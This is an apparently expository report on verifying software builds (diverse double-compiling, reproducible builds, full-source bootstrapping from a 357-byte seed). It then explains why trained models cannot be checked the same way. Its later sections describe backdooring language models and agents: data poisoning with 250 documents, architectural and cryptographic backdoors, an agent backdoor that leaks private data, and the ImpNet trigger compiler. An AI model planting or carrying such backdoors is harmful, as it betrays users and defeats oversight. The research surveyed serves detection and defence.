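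Even a tester who has a trustworthy compiler has reasons not to use it for everything. For DDC, it only has to compile one program, so it might be slow or lack features that people need. Wheeler's more important reason is that users who relied on it for everything would depend completely on one compiler, and an attacker who corrupted it later would face no check. With DDC, each compiler serves as a check on the other.

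### A corrupted tool on both sides

Malka and colleagues argue that DDC would miss their attack on NixOS, in which a corrupted `strip` adds a backdoor to finished binaries. DDC replaces the compiler but not `strip`, so the same corrupted `strip` processes both the original compiler and the rebuilt one. Both are tampered with in the same way, so comparing them shows no difference.

This is correct if the tester replaces only the compiler. But Wheeler's 2009 method already covered the general problem, because "compiler" in it can mean any set of programs the tester wants to check, including the assembler, the linker and even all the software on the machine. `cA` then stands for all those binaries, and `sA` for all their source code. The tester rebuilds the whole set in a separate trusted environment.

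For NixOS, the set would include `strip`. The tester wouldn't even need a second version of `strip` from other developers. Since `stage1` doesn't have to match anything, the tester could leave it unstripped:

1. A separate trusted toolchain builds `stage1`, which includes a new `strip` compiled from clean source code. No old copy of `strip` touches it.
2. The tools in `stage1` build `stage2`, and the new `strip` processes the results.
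3. The tester compares `stage2` with the original binaries, which contain the backdoor, and finds that they differ.

This follows from Wheeler's reasoning, but Malka and colleagues didn't test it. It would also take much more work than checking a compiler alone, because every program in the set has to build deterministically and the trusted environment has to be able to build all of them. Wheeler left the assembler and linker out of his GCC test because including them would have made the experiment harder. He regarded adding them later as merely a matter of more effort, and the strip attack shows why it is important to check tools besides the compiler.

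### Can DDC check hardware?

Some of what people call hardware, such as a processor's microcode and the program that starts a computer, is really software, and DDC can cover it in the usual way. Running the check on a different type of processor also protects it against sabotage that affects only one type. But the user still runs the finished compiler on an ordinary processor, and a match is no evidence that this processor is sound.

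Wheeler thinks that the method could in theory be extended to chips. Engineers use computers to turn a chip's design into a physical layout, so a sabotaged chip in one of those computers could corrupt the next chip, much as a sabotaged compiler corrupts the next compiler. The design would replace the source code in the test, and the finished chip would replace the binary. He considers such an attack much less likely than one on software, because it is hard to make a chip recognise the design of another chip, and attackers have easier ways to sabotage hardware.

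The main technical obstacle is comparing the chips. Two files are either identical or not, but chips have small defects, so even two untampered copies differ slightly. Electron microscopes might be able to show that two chips are close enough. Wheeler also points to an X-ray technique, reported in 2019, that might let engineers examine an entire chip without damaging it.

There is also a legal obstacle, because chip designers buy parts of their designs from other companies under contracts that often forbid them to see how those parts work inside. Manufacturers also adjust the layout in ways that they don't reveal to the designers, so the designers may not know what the finished chip is supposed to look like. A tester who overcame all this would have checked only one chip, and would have to repeat the work for the next one from the same factory.

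## Reproducible builds and building from a minimal binary

Diverse double-compiling checks one compiler, or one set of tools, at a time, but a Linux distribution ships tens of thousands of packages, and most users download them already compiled. Reproducible builds let outsiders rebuild a package and check that they get exactly the published file, which exposes tampering during or after the build but not a tool that was corrupt from the start. Bootstrappable builds address corrupt tools by shrinking the bootstrap seed, the binary from which the other tools are built, until a person can read it.

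### Why identical source code gives different binaries

A reproducible build gives bit-for-bit the same output whenever the inputs are the same. Ordinary builds often don't, because details of the machine or the build time end up in the binary. A program that displays its build date will differ if it is built on another day. Some builds store the name of the folder they ran in, as GCC's did in Wheeler's test, and others pack files into an archive in the order the disk lists them. These differences don't change what the program does, but a single different bit makes a comparison of two builds fail.

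Most of these causes have simple remedies. The build can sort the file names and always run in a folder with the same name. The `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` variable gives tools a fixed date to use instead of the current one. NixOS and Guix also run each build in an isolated environment that contains only the inputs listed in its recipe, so other libraries on the machine can't affect the result.

Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, measured how reproducible builds are in nixpkgs, the package collection behind NixOS. They took 17 snapshots from July 2017 to April 2023, rebuilt the packages in 2024, and compared the results with the files the project had originally published. The 709,816 builds took 14,296 hours. More than 99% of the packages in each snapshot still built successfully. The share that was bit-for-bit identical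 ranged from 69% to 91%, with an upward trend, except in June 2020.

The exception came from a change to one tool. A new version of pip, which installs Python packages, changed how it compiled Python files, and the share of reproducible Python packages fell by almost 90 percentage points, to 6%. The share had recovered to 98% by April 2023. Perl packages stayed above 98% throughout, while Haskell packages remained at around 60%.

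Malka and colleagues looked for causes using diffoscope, a program that unpacks two versions of a file and lists the differences. All their rebuilds ran in 2024 and none of the original builds did, so a "2024" that appeared only in the new version was almost certainly a build date. They found dates in 14.8% of the packages they examined this way. Stored settings of the build machine and randomly generated build numbers accounted for 2.2% each, and the operating system version for 1.3%. Together, these four causes explained only about a fifth of the failures.

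The study also examined 100 randomly chosen fixes and found no sign in 93 of them that the programmer was thinking about reproducibility. Most were routine updates that happened to remove the problem. Progress of this kind can easily reverse, as it did in 2020. Volunteers monitor a small set of core NixOS packages, and more than 95% of those have been reproducible since May 2019. This suggests that monitoring helps, although core packages probably get more attention anyway.

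### How rebuilders compare results

Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, saves a `.buildinfo` file for each package it builds, listing the exact versions of the tools and libraries used. Debian's developers designed the format in 2014 (Levsen, 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*). A rebuilder downloads those versions, builds the package from the same source code, and checks whether the result has the same hash as the official file. The server at reproduce.debian.net does this continuously using rebuilderd, a program the Reproducible Builds project developed to monitor the official packages of Linux distributions (Reproducible Builds, 2026).

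Debian's reproducibility rates are high, but they measure different things. In October 2025 Reproducible Builds listed 96.3% of the 37,679 source packages in forky, Debian's next release, as reproducible on ordinary PC processors. The tests build each package twice under deliberately different conditions and compare the results. In May 2026 It's FOSS reported a rate of 98.29% from rebuilds of official packages, with 23,731 matches and 414 failures. That rate covers only packages that are the same for every type of processor. These are mostly scripts, documentation and data, so the rate is weak evidence about compiled programs, which are what a corrupted compiler would attack.

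Debian's software now keeps new packages out of the next release if nobody can reproduce them, according to Gevers (2026) in *Re: bits from the release team*. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions.

A high reproducibility rate protects users only if somebody compares the files before users install them. Malka and colleagues argue that this would take signed results from several independent builders and a package manager that refuses any file on which those builders disagree. They write that, with few exceptions, this infrastructure does not exist yet. Debian users can look up the reproducibility status of their packages with a tool that van Baal-Ilić announced in 2025, but only after the packages are installed.

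### When every rebuilder gets the same bad file

If three organisations rebuild a package independently, an attacker who breaks into Debian's build machine also has to break into theirs, or the hashes will differ. This protects well against attacks like the one on SolarWinds.

To match the official file bit for bit, rebuilders have to use the official compiler. In Wheeler's notation, every rebuilder computes c(*s*, *x*) with the same source code *s* and the same compiler *x*. If *x* is corrupted, they all get the same corrupted binary, so adding more rebuilders doesn't expose the corruption. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (Courtès, 2022) says that such a process "just reproducibly builds a malicious binary".

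The nixpkgs study has the same limitation. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann downloaded the tools for each build from NixOS's official server so that they could test packages independently of one another. The 91% is therefore evidence that the builds are deterministic, but not that the tools are clean. Malka and colleagues note that in the later attack through `strip`, anyone who rebuilt NixOS from the corrupted seed would get the same payload, bit for bit.

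Malicious source code also gets through. People who rebuilt the XZ library from its release archives would have reproduced the backdoor.

Rebuilders could start from different compilers if they compiled the compiler twice and compared only the final binaries, as in diverse double-compiling (DDC). They would need a second compiler with a separate history, which they could build up from a minimal binary.

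### From 357 bytes to GCC

Courtès notes that Debian traditionally built each new GCC with the GCC from the previous Debian release. Every Guix package recipe must name all its inputs, so the developers also had to list the ready-made binaries that the builds start from. At first these took up about 250 MiB.

In April 2023 Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) announced a chain of builds that starts from a program of 357 bytes, about 730,000 times smaller. The program is called hex0, and it does one very simple thing. It reads text that contains pairs of hexadecimal digits, ignores the comments, and writes one byte for each pair. This is how the `times10` function from the beginning of this report would look as source code for hex0:

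```
48 8d 04 3f   # put x + x into the result
48 8d 04 f8   # add eight times x
c3            # return
```

The output would be the nine bytes that the C compiler produced. The source code of hex0 is in the same notation, with a comment explaining each instruction, so a reader can check the binary against it digit by digit, which would be impractical for a C compiler. The reader still has to understand the machine instructions, but the binary is only 714 digits long.

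Each program in the chain makes it a little easier to write the next one:

1. hex0 builds hex1, which leads to hex2. These let the programmer give names to places in the code. In hex0 she has to calculate the distance of every jump by hand, and recalculate it whenever she inserts an instruction.
2. M0 replaces names of instructions with their digits, so it is a simple assembler.
3. With M0, the chain builds a compiler for a small part of C, whose source code is in assembly language. That compiler leads to M2-Planet, which handles more of C.
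4. M2-Planet compiles GNU Mes, an interpreter for the language Scheme with about 5,000 lines of simple C. Mes then runs MesCC, a C compiler whose source code is in Scheme.
5. MesCC compiles a patched version of tcc, the small C compiler from Wheeler's tests.
6. tcc makes it possible to build GCC 2.95.3, which dates from 2001. That leads to GCC 4.9.4, then to a current GCC, and from there to the rest of the system.

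Jeremiah Orians created stage0-posix, the package for the first three steps. Jan Nieuwenhuizen wrote Mes, and the DDC test of the Mes binary checked this part of the chain.

The detour through old versions of GCC is necessary because its developers began using C++ in the compiler. Since version 4.8, released in 2013, building GCC has required a C++ compiler, and the usual one is GCC itself. In 2018, the standard C library used by most Linux systems also began to require Python to build. The Guix project asks the maintainers of such programs to take more responsibility for making them buildable from a minimal binary. For now, volunteers have to work around each new requirement.

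The chain worked only on the two common types of PC processor when Guix announced it. It has to be rebuilt for other processors. GCC 2.95.3 can't generate code for RISC-V, a newer processor type, and the first GCC with RISC-V support needed a C++ compiler to build it. Ekaitz Zarraga solved this by adding RISC-V support to the older GCC 4.6.5.

### What the 357 bytes leave out

The small seed is a real achievement, but in 2023 Guix also relied on a ready-made 25 MiB copy of Guile, another Scheme system, to run the early builds. Guix discloses this dependence and describes plans to reduce it. Like `make` in NixOS, Guile starts the builds and could write to their results, so a corrupted copy might be able to insert a backdoor into programs built later in the chain.

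Some packages also depended on binaries from outside the chain. The announcement described a graph of more than 22,000 packages "rooted in a 357-byte program". In a reply on the mailing list, simon pointed out that more than 1,700 of them, about 7% of the collection, depended on the Haskell compiler GHC, which the chain didn't build. Some of these packages have little to do with Haskell, such as a tool for analysing biological data, but use a document converter written in Haskell to produce their documentation. He thought about 450 packages that rely on the language OCaml also depended on binaries from outside the chain.

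The kernel is also a dependency, because even hex0 needs an operating system to load it, read its input and save its output. In Guix this is an ordinary precompiled Linux kernel, which could run something other than the 357 bytes on the disk if it were corrupted. The live-bootstrap project avoids this dependency by starting from builder-hex0, a kernel small enough for its author to write in hex0. According to the *stage0 posix* documentation, the problem is solved "up to the firmware level", and hardware developers are invited to continue down to the transistors.

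Nobody has taken up that invitation with a processor fast enough for ordinary use. The firmware that starts the computer is usually a binary from the manufacturer, and the processor could contain an alteration like A2. Reading the seed cannot rule out such an alteration, though designing one to corrupt this particular chain would be difficult, because the processor would have to recognise a compiler from the instructions it executes.

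One person can check the 357-byte binary in an afternoon, but somebody also has to read the rest of the chain, which is source code. A backdoor in tcc's source code could pass into GCC's binary even if GCC's source code is clean, as in Wheeler's "pop-up" attack. Replacing 250 MiB of binaries with source code makes a review possible, but doesn't mean anyone has done one.

### OCaml, Rust and Go

Every language with a self-hosting compiler has its own version of the problem. People have solved it either by finding old software that can still be used to bootstrap the compiler or by writing new software. For Java, Ricardo Wurmus found a route through several abandoned programs, starting with a Java compiler written in C++. Rust needed new software, a partial compiler in C++ called mrustc. In *Debootstrapping without Archeology*, Courant, Lepiller and Scherer (2022) explain that mrustc can build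 version 1.39 of the official Rust compiler, which builds 1.40, and so on up to 1.56. Each version takes about three hours to build, so they estimate one or two days for all of them.

Courant and colleagues wrote new software for OCaml, in a project called Camlboot. They wanted to save programmers' time and didn't mind wasting the computer's. Writing a complete OCaml compiler in another language would have been a huge job, so they divided the task:

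1. They wrote an interpreter that can run most OCaml programs. They used only a small part of the language for it, which they named MiniML.
2. They wrote a compiler for MiniML in Scheme, and used it to compile the interpreter.
3. The interpreter ran the official OCaml compiler directly from its source code, and that compiler then compiled itself.

OCaml made this easier because its programs run the same way even if an interpreter ignores the type declarations. Courant and colleagues could leave out type checking, one of the more laborious parts of a compiler. The final version took about two person-months of work. On one task, the official compiler ran 27,500 times more slowly in the interpreter than it normally does, but the entire process still finished in under four hours, compared with less than two minutes for an ordinary build of OCaml.

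Camlboot also provides the independent second compiler that DDC needs. Courant and colleagues used it to check the bootstrap binary of OCaml 4.07.1, and the files matched. They conclude that this proves the binary contains no trusting-trust attack. Wheeler's theorem supports this conclusion only if the tools used in the check were sound. Camlboot needs a Scheme system, and it needs a C compiler to build the program that runs its output. A backdoor in either that targeted OCaml could in principle have spoiled the check, though such an attack would be far more elaborate than one on the OCaml binary alone.

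Go's developers reduce the work by fixing in advance which older release can build each new one. The Go compiler was written in C up to version 1.4 and has been written in Go since. Version 1.*N* now needs version 1.*M*, where *M* is *N* − 2 rounded down to an even number, so Go 1.24 and 1.25 both need Go 1.22. A programmer with only a C compiler, which can come from a chain like Guix's, can build 1.4, 1.17, 1.20, 1.22 and 1.24 in that order. The rule lets the developers use newer language features in a compiler that can still be built starting from C, though it adds a step about once a year.

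Haskell is harder to bootstrap. In 2017 Wurmus got an old Haskell compiler running without a Haskell binary, but it lacked many features that GHC's source code uses. Courant and colleagues reported in 2022 that nobody had completed the route from that compiler to GHC.

### Starting from a shell

A different kind of seed is the shell, the program that carries out commands typed into a terminal. Almost every computer with Linux or macOS has one, and it can also run scripts, which are text files. Huberdeau (2026), in *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell*, a master's thesis at the Université de Montréal, uses this to start from a C compiler that people can read. (POSIX is a standard that many shells follow.)

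The compiler, pnut-sh, translates C into a shell script. Since pnut-sh is itself a C program, Huberdeau could use it to translate its own source code. The first full version of the resulting script has 6,226 lines, according to the project's release page (udem-dlteam, *Releases*). Somebody compared every line with the C source, which took about ten hours. A backdoor in the script would have to be in those lines, in plain text.

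The script can't compile tcc directly, because pnut-sh doesn't support features such as decimal fractions and unsigned numbers. udem-dlteam's *Pnut*, the project's documentation, describes how a second compiler, pnut-exe, fills the gap:

1. pnut-sh translates the C source code of pnut-exe into a shell script.
2. That script can turn C into machine code, so it compiles pnut-exe again, this time into a fast binary.
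3. pnut-exe compiles tcc, which recompiles itself a few times and can then be used to build GCC.

Huberdeau says in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2025) that with pnut-exe, live-bootstrap reaches tcc in about a minute instead of more than ten. The chain works only on PC processors so far. In February 2026, Huberdeau was still packaging the steps from the shell to tcc so that others could repeat them.

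A participant in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) objected that every POSIX shell he knew of was written in C and compiled with a C compiler, so building a C compiler from a shell is circular. It also means starting from a much bigger binary. The bash shell in the system that Malka and colleagues built is 1,327 kilobytes, too large for anyone to read digit by digit.

Huberdeau's defence against a corrupted shell is that a tester can run the same script in bash, ksh, dash and zsh, which different people wrote, and compare the results. Unlike different compilers, the shells should all produce the same bytes, because they all run the same program and its output doesn't depend on how the shell was built. This works well against an attack on a single shell, whose output would differ from the others'. It is weaker if the shells share a history, for instance because the tester's distribution compiled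 all four with the same GCC.

### What each practice removes from the trusted computing base

Reproducible builds reduce users' reliance on whoever compiled the software, while a full-source bootstrap reduces their reliance on the tools.

| What users rely on | Reproducible builds with independent rebuilders | Full-source bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| The people and machines that built the published file | Not unless they and the rebuilders are all compromised | Still relied on, unless users build everything themselves |
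| Ready-made compilers and other tools | Still relied on | Only the seed and, in Guix in 2023, the copy of Guile |
| The source code | Still relied on | Still relied on, including every program in the chain |
| Kernel, firmware and processor | Less, if the rebuilders use different ones | Still relied on |

The two practices work best together. If several people start from the 357 bytes on different machines and all build identical GCC binaries, an attacker would have to corrupt something they share, such as the source code, to compromise them all. A user could then download that GCC without repeating the work.

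Very few distributions offer this. Guix does so for most of its packages, and a smaller project, stagex, describes itself as *A container-native, full-source bootstrapped, and reproducible toolchain*. NixOS starts from about twenty prebuilt programs. Debian's reproducibility rule doesn't require a package's build tools to come from a readable seed. When Huberdeau announced his thesis, Josefsson suggested in *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell* (2026) that the work might become part of a bootstrap build of Debian.

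Effort probably explains much of the difference. A maintainer can often make a package reproducible by removing a date, and sometimes a routine update is enough. For a bootstrap, somebody has to find or write a working route for each language and keep it working as compilers change. In a discussion of fjfaase's *Show HN*, a forum post about another small C compiler, one reader linked to a document that describes the route from hex0 to Linux in 181 steps.

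## Why neither training data nor weights can be read like source code

Checking a compiler is worth the trouble because people can then learn what a binary does by reading its source code. To get the same kind of assurance about a trained model, they would need something to read in place of source code. This table lists the closest matches.

| Trained model | Counterpart in software | What people can learn by reading it |
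|---|---|---|
| Training data | Source code | The content of each document, but not what the model will learn from all of them |
| Training code | Source code | How the training works and how the model's parts connect |
| Settings, including random numbers | Source code | Their values, but seldom their effect |
| Starting weights | Source code | Almost nothing |
| Training software and hardware | Compiler | As much as with other software and hardware |
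| Finished weights | Binary | Some particular behaviours, but not everything the model will do |

If a developer published everything in the first four rows, and an outsider repeated the training and got exactly the same weights, the match would show that the weights came from the declared inputs. After a similar match with a compiler, the outsider would only need to read the source, but nobody could read all of a model's declared inputs or work out their effect by reading them.

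Training software also does a different job from a compiler. The rules of C determine what `times10` means, so the source code is enough to show that a binary that multiplies by six is wrong. Training data doesn't determine a single correct set of weights, because different random numbers can lead to different weights that fit the same data equally well. For a model, correspondence can therefore only mean that the declared training procedure produces those weights. Tampered training software can break that correspondence, as a tampered compiler can, but restoring it wouldn't show how the model will behave.

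### Training data

A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for each of its weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards, that is 260 billion tokens. If four tokens are about three words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 6,500 years to read it all. In practice, developers can read samples and filter the rest with software.

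An attacker needs to get only a few documents past them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how few in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of the researchers worked at the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in each set of training data. They ran every combination three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

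The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers added the trigger to 300 ordinary passages and measured the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

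The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of that model's training data. If all documents were equally long, a reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

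Software could easily catch these particular documents because random tokens look nothing like normal text, but filtering may not always be enough. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bouaziz and colleagues made a model learn chosen responses to particular prompts without including them in the training data.

Source code can also hide an attack in very little text. The 2003 attempt on the Linux kernel used two lines, but developers who read them could work out from the rules of C what they would do. The researchers had to train the models to learn that 100 poisoned documents would fail to create a backdoor and 250 would succeed, because nobody could have worked that out by reading the documents.

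The study is weaker evidence about finished chatbots. In its summary, Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. Developers normally train a model further to be a helpful assistant and refuse dangerous requests, and the researchers didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage would survive this. In a separate experiment, they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

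They also poisoned the later stage directly by training an existing assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

### Code, settings and starting weights

The comparison holds best for training code, which is ordinary source code. This code also defines the network's structure, where an attacker can hide a backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes networks with an extra branch that does nothing until the trigger appears and then overrides the normal result. Retraining doesn't remove the branch, because it is part of the structure and doesn't depend on particular weights.

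Langford and colleagues built a backdoor into a network's architecture, then reset all the network's weights and retrained it on clean images. The backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while the success rate of one planted through poisoned data fell below 2%. A reviewer can find the branch that creates an architectural backdoor by reading the code, but only 37% of the professional reviewers in Langford's study noticed it.

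Training settings are short enough for anyone to read, but people usually learn their effect by experiment. One setting, the batch size, determines how many examples the training program processes before each adjustment of the weights. Souly and colleagues found that when they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suspect the number of separate adjustments matters, but haven't confirmed it.

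Developers often download another developer's finished weights and train them further for a new task. The new model's "source" then includes something like a ready-made binary, and its developer is in much the same position as a programmer who uses a downloaded compiler to build a new one.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested whether training on clean examples removes a backdoor from agents, models that use websites and other software on a user's behalf. Their starting models already had a backdoor for sending private information to an attacker's server. They report that the attack remained effective after the clean training. Bad examples made up a quarter or half of the earlier training data, which is a large share, but an attacker who supplies the starting weights can poison a model that heavily.

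If a developer instead starts from random weights, an attacker who chooses the random numbers can use them to hide a backdoor, even though the weights seem to contain nothing to review.

### Undetectable backdoors

The proof comes from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that decides on loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, for example to the last digits of the amount.

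They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from one that honest training would have produced. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A test may do slightly better than guessing, but its advantage has to shrink towards zero as the models get larger. In the weaker, black-box version of the definition, the tester can only give the model inputs and look at the outputs. In the stronger, white-box version, the tester also has the model's structure and all its weights.

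Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the owner of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature check to the model, which then gives the attacker's answer whenever part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the original and altered models disagree. The result assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, someone who inspects the weights may find the signature check, which the method isn't designed to hide.

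The white-box result covers much simpler networks. The main example, called random Fourier features, has one hidden layer and makes its decision as follows:

```
h(x) = sign( w1·cos(2π(g1·x + b1)) + ... + wm·cos(2π(gm·x + bm)) )
```

Here x is the input, written as a list of numbers, and g1·x means multiplying each number in x by the matching number in another list, g1, and adding up the results. The values g and b are random, and training sets only the values w, which determine how much each cosine counts. A positive sum might mean "approve" and a negative one "refuse".

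The attacker picks a secret key k, which is a list of numbers, and draws every g so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then moves each cosine by half a turn, plus some number of full turns, which reverses its sign. For instance, if g1·x + b1 is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If g1·k is 3.5, adding k raises the value to 3.6 and the cosine becomes −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the decision does too. Most of the numbers in k are zero, which keeps the change to the input small.

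Anyone who has k can confirm the pattern with a few multiplications, but without k the values look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an efficient test for the pattern would solve difficult problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the assumption that nobody can solve these problems efficiently. For a similar network that uses ReLU hidden units instead, the proof relies on the difficulty of detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

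The attacker changes only the random numbers. The client can choose the training data and the code, and can even demand a proof that the company used them. The backdoor stays undetectable even if the company publishes the random numbers afterwards, so an outsider who repeated the training from all the published inputs would get exactly the same weights and find nothing wrong with the inputs. To prevent this, the client can supply the random numbers, or several parties can generate them together by a method that works as long as one of them is honest.

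This theorem covers only simple networks, so it doesn't show that backdoors in large language models are undetectable. Training normally changes all of the many layers in those models, which might destroy a backdoor that depends on a pattern in the starting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive. But if the cryptographic assumptions are true, no efficient detector can work reliably on every kind of network, because it would fail on the simple ones.

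### Later attacks and defences

The 2022 backdoor has two practical weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that people without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the attacker's.

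Their own construction covers deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training, and whose remaining layers don't greatly magnify or shrink differences between inputs. The owner of the key can alter any input while hardly affecting the output, which could make the model treat two very different images as nearly the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such a pair of inputs. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell a backdoored model from one without a backdoor, because training with or without the backdoor produces almost the same probability distribution over models.

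Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody knows where they are. A backdoored model therefore differs from a clean one mainly in what its trainer knows. By contrast, a backdoored compiler binary always differs from the clean one, and a defender who has both can compare them.

Other researchers have tried to cover more realistic networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box result to language models with an advanced technique for scrambling programs. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the technique is far from practical, and even the honest models would have to contain scrambled code. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, claim a proof for ordinary image classifiers. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor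 Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that this proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights, not with the original. They conjecture but do not prove that their own method for image classifiers is undetectable.

Backdoors from poisoned data are harder to hide in this cryptographic sense. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples, such as the response to each prompt. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with 1,000 such examples can train a model the same way to recognise them. If the rule for triggers is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and the defender could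 reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

The defender's examples must include inputs that set off the backdoor. An investigator may have such inputs after an attack, but someone inspecting a new model usually won't. The result also doesn't apply to attackers who choose the random numbers or edit the weights directly.

A defender can also watch for triggers while the model is in use. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which the attacker must plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen input. The defender, given a model and one input, must decide whether that input is the trigger. An efficient defence exists if the model belongs to a class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general circuits, the networks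 of logic gates that can represent almost any practical computation. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so the positive result does not guarantee an efficient defence for them in general.

Training a suspect model a little more may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs and the usual training method leaves all its weights unchanged.

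*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that some backdoors can be made harmless without anyone finding them. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except for one secret pair, 472 and 10. A user who wants that sum can pick a random number u, have the program calculate 472 + u and 10 − u, and then have it add the two results. The u cancels out, and the program almost certainly never receives the secret pair. The paper proved that related methods work for models if the correct answers nearly follow certain kinds of simple mathematical function, but a chatbot's task has no known structure of this sort.

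### What people can read from weights

Interpretability researchers can explain some of a model's behaviour from its weights and internal calculations. For example, they can run an image classifier on pictures of cats and dogs, record one layer's outputs, and find the direction that best separates the two groups. This shows how the network represents a distinction that the researchers already had in mind.

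Every network that can tell categories apart has directions that distinguish them, so finding one doesn't show whether the network has a backdoor. Eggen and colleagues built their attack by strengthening one that the network had learned in normal training. They conjecture that nobody can reliably tell a strengthened direction from an ordinary one in practice.

Other methods search for the trigger itself. For each category, Neural Cleanse calculates the smallest change that makes a classifier put other images into that category. If one category needs an unusually small change, the program flags the model. This works well for triggers such as a small patch in the corner of an image, but it can miss triggers spread over the whole picture. Choudhary and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors on their backdoored classifiers. The detectors scored 0.12 on average, where 0 means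 guessing and 1 means perfect detection. Boisvert and colleagues report that a weight-based detector also failed to catch the backdoors in their agents.

These particular detectors failed, and better ones may find the same backdoors. Still, a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model is clean, because it covers only the kinds of trigger its designers thought of.

Reading a binary is laborious too, but the processor's manual defines every instruction, so a patient reader can work out what a changed byte in `times10` does. Each weight also has an exact role as a multiplier in the network, but a single behaviour can depend on a great many weights. The researchers who checked the seL4 kernel could compare its binary with the C code one function at a time, and they knew which parts they had left out. An investigator who has explained one behaviour of a language model has no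 such list of functions to work through, so they can't say how much remains unexplained.

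## Hidden changes made by machine-learning software

Running a machine-learning model requires software that loads its weights, translates its calculations into instructions for a particular chip, and often supplies random numbers. An attacker who alters this software can change how the model behaves without altering the training data or the weights, much as Thompson's compiler put a backdoor into `login` without changing its source code. Some of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated work this way, while others also need specially prepared weights or data.

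### A malicious compiler for models

Developers usually describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, then use a deep-learning compiler to turn it into a fast program for a phone or a graphics chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) altered TVM, a widely used open-source compiler of this kind. When the altered version compiles a model, it adds a small detector for a trigger in the input and a switch that replaces the model's answer with the attacker's whenever the detector fires.

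Nobody can find this backdoor in the training data, the training code or the weights, because it doesn't exist until somebody compiles the model. Testing the compiled model is unlikely to reveal it either. For images, the trigger is a pattern in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, made by changing colour values by a single step, which people can't see. There are 2<sup>300</sup> possible patterns. For text, the trigger is the spacing between uses of the word "and". In Clifford and colleagues' example, there are 9<sup>7</sup>, or about 4.8 million, possible spacings, and the one they chose occurs nowhere in Wikipedia. A defender who knew the scheme could use a computer to try all of these spacings, but no computer could try all the image patterns.

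The trigger worked every time, and the model's accuracy on other inputs didn't change. Clifford and colleagues argued that most known defences would fail because they examine the data, the weights or the model's ordinary outputs. Running the model twice, with a little random noise added to the input the second time, might help. The noise would destroy the trigger, so two very different outputs would suggest a backdoor. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise.

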